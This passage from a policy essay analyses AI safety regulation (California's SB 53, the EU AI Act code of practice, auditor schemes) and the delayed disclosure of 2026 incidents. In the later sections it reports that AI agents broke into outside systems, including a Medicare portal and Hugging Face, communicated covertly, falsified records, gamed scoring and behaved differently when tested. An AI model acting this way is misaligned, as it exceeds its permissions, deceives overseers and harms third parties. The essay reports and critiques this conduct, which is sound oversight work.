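### Why a company may promise less

If the state punishes a company for missing its own standard, the company can avoid punishment by lowering the standard. Suppose that a developer releases ten models a year and usually tests them for 30 days, but expects to rush one out after 20. If it promises 30 days voluntarily, it faces some embarrassment once a year. Once each breach can bring a fine, its lawyers may advise it to promise 20 days. Its tests haven't changed, but critics can no longer call the rushed release a broken promise, and staff who want the full 30 days can no longer cite the promise to argue for them.

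The size of the fine affects how much a developer will promise. Suppose customers' trust in the stronger promise is worth $5 million a year to the developer. If it breaks that promise once a year and the fine is $1 million, it still gains by promising 30 days. If the fine is $50 million, it does better to promise 20. The low maximum fine in SB 53 therefore weakens enforcement, but it also does less to discourage strong promises. A state that wanted to raise the fine would also need to set a minimum standard, or companies could respond by promising almost nothing.

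Under SB 53, a company that follows a weak framework is safer from a fine than one that breaks a demanding framework once. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this problem, because a developer that wrote an unusually weak protocol would have risked looking careless next to its competitors.

Companies may also hide good conduct. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) explains why. A firm that voluntarily does more than the law requires reveals that it can do so cheaply, and a regulator with discretion may then demand more of it. A firm with low costs may therefore prefer to look like its less capable competitors.

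Suppose a developer finds a cheap way to test every model for three months. If it publishes this, officials learn that a three-month rule would be affordable, at least for this company. California's attorney general can't impose such a rule under SB 53, so the immediate danger to the company is small. But legislators could, and they cited existing frameworks when they passed SB 53. Some developers would welcome such a rule because it would cost their rivals more than it cost them.

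### Did the frameworks become vaguer?

The most striking evidence that legal duties discourage firm promises comes from Anthropic, which removed the pledge to pause from its framework less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic had supported SB 53 and gave other reasons for the change. Fear of the law's $1 million fine is also a poor explanation, because a pause of even a few days would have cost the company far more. In the same revision, Anthropic made its promises about reports more precise.

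The evidence so far doesn't show that SB 53 made companies' safety frameworks generally vaguer. OpenAI, for example, retained its promise to halt development of a Critical model that lacks adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks had become fuller, but a longer document can also be vaguer. A proper check would compare the same clauses before and after January 2026, at companies the law covers and at companies it doesn't.

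A company may be able to limit its legal exposure more easily by keeping two documents. If courts treat only OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, the company could break a promise in its Preparedness Framework without breaching its duty under that law to follow its framework. It still couldn't legally make misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, and federal consumer law may offer another remedy. But few people would think to ask which of the two similar documents the state can enforce.

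### Auditors whom the companies choose

SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but doesn't require the developer to use any. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws on outside checks, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Bauer-Kahan said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

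California's AB 1405 and SB 813 don't require any AI developer to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, have interests that would impair their objectivity, or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of organisations with a government credential.

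A developer's main reason to pay for such an audit is that it may reduce the developer's liability if its AI causes harm. This rewards outside checking, but it also gives the developer a reason to look for an auditor who will find little. Suppose there are five registered auditors and one approves almost every client. A company that wants a favourable report to show a court will prefer that auditor, which gives the other four a reason to become more lenient to avoid losing business.

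Critics of such schemes can therefore argue that companies are choosing their own inspectors. The independence rules cover auditors who own shares in a client or used to work there. They presumably allow auditors who simply hope to be hired again, since otherwise no company could pay for its own audit. The state could address this by assigning auditors itself and charging companies the fee. Even then, an honest auditor could confirm that a company followed its own rules without showing that the rules are adequate, as with the certification of Responsible Care.

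On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order bringing some of the deadlines forward by about a year. In it, he asked experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws and raised the possibility of credentialed inspectors inside frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch". In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce listed kill switches among its objections to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed three weeks later.

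Other states are adding their own requirements. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required them in California. Compulsory audits prevent companies from avoiding inspection altogether, as California's new laws still allow them to do. But where companies choose and pay their auditors, lenient auditors still have an advantage over strict ones.

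## The European Union's code of practice: a voluntary code backed by law

California can fine a large developer that breaks rules it wrote for itself. European Union law requires developers to control the risks of their models, and a code written by independent experts describes one way to do so.

The duties come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

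These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### What a signature changes

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, with three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the code and follows it has less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

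Suppose two companies release equally capable models. The first has signed the code and sends the Commission the reports it describes. The second hasn't signed, so it has to persuade officials that its own procedures, which may even be better, are good enough, without an agreed list to point to. But signing doesn't guarantee that the first company will avoid enforcement. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

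By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were not on the list.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some merit even though the code doesn't bind Meta, because officials may use it as a benchmark when they judge a company that chose another way to comply.

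The number of signatories is weak evidence of safety, because the chapter matters only to companies whose models pose systemic risk. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, and several signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are probably not among them.

### Old promises and new ones

As under the Seoul commitments, each company writes a safety framework, chooses its own thresholds (called "risk tiers") and holds back a model if the risk is unacceptable. But the code requires measurable thresholds, including at least one that the company's model hasn't reached. The company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and estimate when it will have a model that crosses the next threshold.

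The code also limits companies' choice of which dangers to assess. They must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, so they have promised the EU to assess dangers that they have removed from their own policies, such as persuasion (OpenAI) and nuclear weapons (Anthropic).

The code also contains a rule similar to the pledge that Anthropic gave up in February 2026. A signatory may "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Unlike Anthropic's old pledge, the rule makes no exception for when rivals are careless. But the company decides what is acceptable, and it might argue that a risk is acceptable because other companies' models pose it anyway. It would have to justify that reasoning in detail to the AI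 Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The White House and Seoul promises were vague about outside evaluation. Under the code, a company that uses no outside evaluators before a release has to justify this to the AI Office. After a release, a company must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. It can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. It doesn't have to give this access if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the whole process.

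Signatories must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which earlier promises lacked:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. Theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody gets hurt, whereas in California it counts only if it leads to death or injury.

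Some of the chapter's requirements are more precise than others. Two people could easily agree on whether a report arrived within five days, but they might disagree about whether a safeguard was "appropriate", a word that appears throughout the text. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, a public authority now takes part in such disputes and can penalize a company that loses.

### What the Commission can do

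Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% maximum applies when turnover exceeds €500 million.

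For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue, while California's maximum fine per violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue.

*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks the greater danger for a company is having to stop using a system until it can prove that it complies.

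These penalties apply to every company that offers such a model in the EU, whether or not it signed the code. They therefore resemble the penalty on both firms in the two-firm example more closely than a lone pledge does. But a developer could delay facing them by releasing its model outside the EU first, if the lead mattered more to it than the lost European sales.

### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because he is a lawyer who represents model providers.

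Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

After OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time" for providers to get their practices in order. He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it wouldn't have to rely on companies' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

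Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents escaped during internal tests, while the Act mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU. The code also explicitly covers development before release. If the sceptical lawyers are right, signatories promised to control risks at a stage the law doesn't clearly cover, and the Commission may be unable to fine them for breaking that part of the promise.

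On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, which were in Europe and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon three days later that investigations were possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). There has apparently been no fine or market restriction against a general-purpose model under the Act.

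A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December under different rules, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta about such apps under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Informing the regulator and informing the public

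A company can be open with the AI Office and tell the public very little, because the code's main reports go to officials and the public has a right to much less information.

| Document | What the AI Office must get | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Report on a model's risks and safeguards | The full text by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | A summary on the same condition, without sensitive details |
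| Report on a serious incident | A first version within 2 to 15 days | Nothing |
| Details of the model's design | A full description on request | Nothing |
| Summary of training data | The public version | The same version, under the Act itself |

The system card from the first section accurately reported ten reassuring tests and omitted an alarming eleventh. Under the code, the company would have to give the AI Office all results that matter for understanding the risk, including the eleventh test, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public summary needs only a "high-level" description of the results, so a citizen might never learn about the eleventh test.

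The code also sets no date for that summary. If a company repeated Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI Office would promptly receive at least an interim report, but the public could again wait 22 days. California requires a public summary by the release date, so Europeans may learn more from the documents companies publish for California than from those they send to the AI Office.

Keeping some of this confidential is reasonable, since a full description of a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Officials can also read the reports on behalf of citizens who don't have time to.

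But citizens then have to trust the official, as the neighbours of Peach Bottom had to trust the nuclear inspectors. The public can't easily tell whether the AI Office overlooked a warning or decided to be patient. The Commission didn't name the companies that received its first questions about safety. Help Net Security notes that the Commission's public complaint tool doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. Employees can still report breaches anonymously, and companies that build on a model have their own channel.

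The AI Office doesn't know everything either. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't seem to know what their own agents are doing (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The press reports helped the regulator, so public disclosure is useful even when few citizens read it.

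### Rating pledges against the law

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including company pledges and the AI Act. For each, it rates the answers to the same six questions as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| Dimension | Question | Company pledges | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could the people under the rules reasonably accept the public reasons for them? | Failing | Strained |
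| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Failing | Strained |
| Corrigibility | Can an outsider correct or stop the AI system? | Strained | Adequate |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained |
| Subsidiarity | Does each decision rest at the level that can handle it? | Strained | Adequate |
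| Resilience | Would the arrangement survive if one part failed? | Failing | Adequate |

The Act scores one step higher on five dimensions and two steps higher on resilience. Rost's explanation of the failures is relevant to transparency because, when a company writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, more disclosure doesn't give any outsider the power to overrule it.

Rost developed the six dimensions, assigned all 36 ratings alone and calls the results hypotheses for other raters to test. The paper publishes the criteria for each rating, so readers can check the ratings.

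The corrigibility ratings look generous by those criteria. "Adequate" requires an outside authority that has demonstrably used its power to correct systems, but Rost names no case in which an authority had done so under the Act. "Failing" means no outside mechanism exists. Rost says no institution can compel a company to withdraw a model under the pledges, yet he rates them "strained" because companies can correct themselves. He admits that a reviewer could disagree. Lowering both ratings by one step would leave the gap between them unchanged.

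Rost lists three other borderline ratings: the Act's subsidiarity, the Act's resilience, and the pledges' subsidiarity. If a second rater lowered both of the Act's ratings and considered subsidiarity irrelevant to private pledges, the Act and the pledges would each have five dimensions rated strained or failing. The Act would still do better, with no failures to the pledges' four, but a simple count of weak dimensions would not show this.

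The Act's ratings also cover much more than general-purpose models. Its accountability rating is based partly on companies' self-assessment of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and on the slow appointment of national authorities. Sixteen countries missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them, and six still hadn't done so in November 2026, according to 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which cites Politico. But the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, so the delay matters less for frontier developers.

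California's SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a company that breaks its own framework, so Rost is also wrong to describe it as covering only incident reports. Pledges govern the most capable models, so six cases can't show whether the pledges fail because they are voluntary or because such models are hard to supervise. Rost cites evidence that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. The Commission will face that problem in its own test environments, even though the law gives it the power to test.

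### Cost, delay and industry influence

The burden the code imposes depends on how many companies have to do what it describes. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, although they had written the chapter for the few most advanced. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest it.

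The code reduces the burden somewhat by letting smaller companies submit less detailed reports and letting any company reuse earlier assessments that still apply. For the largest developers, much of the work overlaps with the frameworks and system cards they already write. The government has costs too. The drafters supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, because unredacted reports are of little use unless someone has the time and skill to read them.

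The code lets a company submit its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, though companies may still fear that paperwork will hold up a release. Others may object that the law itself was slow, since a year passed before the Commission could enforce the duties. But the experts wrote the code in nine months, while the technical standards for high-risk systems have repeatedly been late and the rules for those systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

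Keeping the code up to date may be harder. The drafters suggested reviewing it roughly every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases, but OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in seven months. Vague terms such as "state of the art" help because the standard they set can rise as methods improve, without anyone rewriting the code.

Critics whom Rost cites say the drafting process gave industry better access than civil society. Supporters can answer that independent experts wrote the drafts and that, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants took part. But the number of participants doesn't show whose comments changed the text, and a large company can afford more lawyers to comment on every draft than a small charity can.

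Companies also know things the drafters needed to know, such as how long a test takes and which safeguards work, so excluding them would probably have produced a worse code. The risk of company influence continues after the drafting. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Most citizens will never hear of the taskforce, but its members may have a say in what "appropriate" means in practice.

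## What outsiders learned about the AI agent incidents of 2026, and when

The European Commission learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press, and others waited longer. In each incident, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves) reached another organisation's systems without permission. Most of the agents were in training or testing. Comparing the dates when the company, the affected organisation and the public learned what had happened gives a rough measure of information asymmetry.

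### The dates

| Agents of | Reached | Happened | Company knew | Affected party knew | Public knew | Who made it public | Wait for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google | Three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press, then Google | 3 to 5 months |
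| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The prime minister | 97 days |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Before 16 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 days |
| Meta | An outside system | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 11 August | Meta | Unclear |
| OpenAI | An outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | Unclear | About 25 September | OpenAI | 5 days |
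| Trajectory Labs, a research firm | Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Unclear | 20 October | By 16 November | Both organisations | Up to 27 days |

The Medicare row is the most complete because an Australian senator asked for the records. On 23 November the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline. (The agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.)

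For the first 54 of the 97 days, OpenAI had the evidence in its records but hadn't found it. Its staff found the case while searching billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government remained unaware of the case for the next 29 days. The company said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed an agency inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

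Voters waited for both OpenAI and their own government to disclose the breach, and the government was largely responsible for the last 14 days of delay. On 18 September, an aide to the minister asked whether OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office heard about the breach only the next day.

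OpenAI's first account was also incomplete, and apparently wrong about credentials. In an email of 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords, and a briefing for the minister repeated this eight days later. On 29 September, Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. There is still no evidence that the model saw any patient's records.

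The reported number of affected websites also changed. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agents' activity on three other government sites looked "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A few days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to "Australian government websites", in the plural. By 10 October it had notified the government of a sixth site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

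### When the company is the last to know

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, noticed the July attack itself and announced it on 16 July. According to The Decoder, OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until at least a week after the trouble began, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The victim and the public therefore knew about the attack for several days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

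This complicates the usual account of information asymmetry, in which the seller knows the product's faults and hides them. OpenAI had better access to the facts than anyone else, but it had to search its records to learn them. A company that doesn't search can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents, and it avoids the cost of searching. Bot Mutiny reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, reviewing its agents' activity costs over $500,000 a day.

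After OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July, and Meta had done the same by 11 August. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to the list and notes that these reports came months after the incidents. On 9 September Reuters reported a fourth case from Anthropic. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's admission led the others to check for incidents, although some may have been investigating already.

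### The incidents nobody announced

The table understates how long outsiders wait to learn of incidents, because it includes only cases that have become public. A breach from May that is still secret would have a longer delay than any listed, but outsiders can't include it in the average.

In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents by 16 November, but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, the public knew of at most about a third of them. No court has tested these figures, and the incidents counted were not necessarily all successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia's *Новости* (2026), the state also says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, mostly without publicity, and that some cases involved employees'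 personal data.

Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. In early August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described similar unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in security evaluations, apparently run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

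Even a prompt disclosure may leave out an unflattering part. OpenAI said its monitors and staff reacted within 20 minutes when an agent escaped on 20 September. California alleges that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. Both accounts could be accurate, but someone who read only OpenAI's would probably assume it had stopped the run almost at once.

### Did a law require any of this?

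No law seems to have clearly required a company to tell the public about any of these incidents. The laws that might have applied require reports to authorities, and most of them don't fit these incidents well.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. The Medicare case almost certainly falls outside it, and so do the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases as far as anyone knows. The Hugging Face attack is more debatable because some of the agents tried to falsify records of what they had done. The state would have to show that this deception was aimed at the developer's controls and revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI would have owed only a confidential report to a state office. Trajectory Labs says the model it used came from Google, so it presumably didn't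 have a frontier developer's duties.

The EU's code, which Meta hasn't signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether the underlying law covers internal tests, and the breaches from April to July happened before the Commission could impose fines.

In Australia, the minister's briefing said that the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications. A taskforce is examining whether anyone committed a crime and whether existing law is adequate, and the government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Laws against breaking into computers don't require the intruder to report the break-in, and data-breach laws usually put that duty on the organisation that held the data, which in this case didn't know it had been breached.

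### Generous disclosure, or disclosure at a convenient time?

Companies can fairly say they disclosed more than they had to. OpenAI searched old records for incidents that no outsider had noticed. On 16 September it adopted a disclosure policy that covers misbehaviour even if nobody was harmed, and published six cases under it. Some would probably not have made the news otherwise, such as one in which a model uploaded a file in order to cite it as a source. A week earlier OpenAI had asked Congress for binding national rules, including compulsory incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

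Openness also brings political pressure. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that within days of OpenAI's July announcement, House members proposed compulsory security audits and a federal power to shut down dangerous models. In the economists' model of forestalling, the easier it is for citizens to learn about a danger, the more companies must do voluntarily to keep them from pushing for regulation. A company that publishes its incidents takes on some of that extra burden, and a rival that says nothing benefits if voters think only one developer has a problem.

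The other reading is that the public learned of incidents when it suited a company, or when someone else made them public. Hugging Face, the Australian prime minister and the press were the first to reveal three of the seven cases in the table. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 25 May, 9 July and 9 August for the six cases of 16 September, so OpenAI had known about them for between 38 and 114 days by then.

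OpenAI's six reports did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had documented it five weeks earlier and had emailed the agency on 10 September. Leaving it out was defensible because the agency had taken the portal offline only the day before the reports were published and was still investigating. But readers of the six reports could easily have thought they had seen the worst. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) lists hidden mistakes, invented data and improvised communication between agents, but no incident involving a government system.

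OpenAI's new policy might not have led to earlier disclosure. An email among the Australian documents, citing news reports, says that OpenAI will publish incidents within six business days if they are ready, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Counting from 12 August, the later deadline would have been 28 August, almost four weeks before the prime minister spoke. But OpenAI's safety leaders decide which incidents need investigating, and they could easily decide that a breach of a foreign government's website needs more than a minor investigation. OpenAI also says that its six reports don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

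Both readings are partly right, because the law requires so little that a company can exceed it and still tell people late. The second explains the timing better. The clearest example is Google, which confirmed its incident only after a press report, at least three months after it happened. The first reading is more convincing for OpenAI's search of its old records, which turned up cases that reporters might never have found.

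### What METR was allowed to see

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two people from METR, the evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the terms of the investigation.

The parties agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI proposed one of them, which was whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The company also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' unauthorised message boards in training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own inquiry or its planned repairs.

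OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' recorded reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

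Within these limits, METR read from about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face's investigators at first believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible. Hiding the answers better as a preventive measure therefore wouldn't remove the agents' reason to attack the scoring.

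The investigation improved because METR complained. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 records, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, the company invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 records selected by a broader search. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and estimated that its records now covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

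METR's analysis still has two weaknesses. AI agents did much of it because the material was too long for three people to read, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR caught several errors and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

The second weakness is that METR wants companies to invite it again. METR acknowledges that while drafting, it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from admitting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. Air accident investigators in the United States don't face this dilemma because airlines can't refuse an investigation.

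The terms of OpenAI's newer access programme for outside researchers are not much looser. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo Research may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the July attack. He can ask for those details, but like METR, he can't request information unless he knows it is missing.

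### How knowledge becomes influence over the rules

The political scientist Nolan McCarty explains in *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (2017) why this can shape regulation even if nobody takes a bribe. In his model, a regulator finds it hard to learn about an industry without help from its firms. The more complex the subject, the more she depends on their information, and the closer policy comes to what they prefer.

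In a made-up example, an official must decide how long a company has to wait before it resumes training after an incident. The company proposes two weeks and provides supporting data. A study by the official's own staff would cost $3 million, so she will accept the proposal if she expects a better answer to be worth less than that to the public. If the technology becomes so complicated that the study would cost $30 million, the company has ten times as much room to propose a wait that suits it, and it can do so without giving her any false figures.

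AI companies have several such advantages at once. They write the thresholds in their safety frameworks, decide what counts as an incident, and choose the tests and the firms that run them. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that one contractor was involved in incidents at all three companies, so hiring an outside tester doesn't guarantee a separate opinion or point of failure.

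Outside evaluators need the companies' permission, and legislators rely on the companies' experts. At the Australian parliament's hearing on 6 October, the main witnesses on what the agents had done included OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and Anthropic. Anthropic said that a review of its own records had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. That may well be true, but the committee could not independently confirm it.

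Companies are also drafting the rules on disclosure. OpenAI pointed out in September that the industry had no common standard for reporting misbehaviour, and offered its own policy as a first step. People who have handled such incidents know things that legislators don't. But a legislature that starts from OpenAI's draft will probably also accept the policy's assumption that the developer decides what needs investigating.

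The 2026 cases show one limit of McCarty's mechanism. A public authority that can demand simple facts, such as dates and counts, and punish false answers can learn a lot without matching the company's expertise. The Australian senator who obtained the emails didn't need to understand how a model works, and neither did whoever asked OpenAI how many times it had lost control of its agents.

### Transparency scores

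Two indexes are meant to save the public from reading every company's documents. The first, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, comes from a group led by Stanford University researchers. It scores developers on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, such as the sources of their training data and how people use the finished model. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

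Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index also measures disclosure, not safety, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its models are less dangerous than those of a company that scored 40.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index does try to judge safety, using a panel of experts to grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very capable systems. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. Google DeepMind had objected to an earlier edition, saying that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. This is plausible, because the panel relies mostly on public documents and on what companies choose to tell it, but a company that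 objects can publish more. Some readers may also discount the grades because the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI.

Neither index could have warned the public about the incidents of 2026, since the experts can't grade what they don't know about. The indexes also risk penalising the wrong company. Suppose two developers have 80 incidents each. One searches its records and reports 27, and the other never looks. Unless the graders give credit for searching, the first will look much more dangerous.

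### What secrecy protects

The usual defence of delaying disclosure is that publicity helps attackers. If OpenAI had announced in August that an agent had found a way into the Medicare statistics portal, other people could have tried the same thing before the agency repaired it. Security researchers routinely keep a flaw secret while the owner fixes it, and the portal was an old system that needed work.

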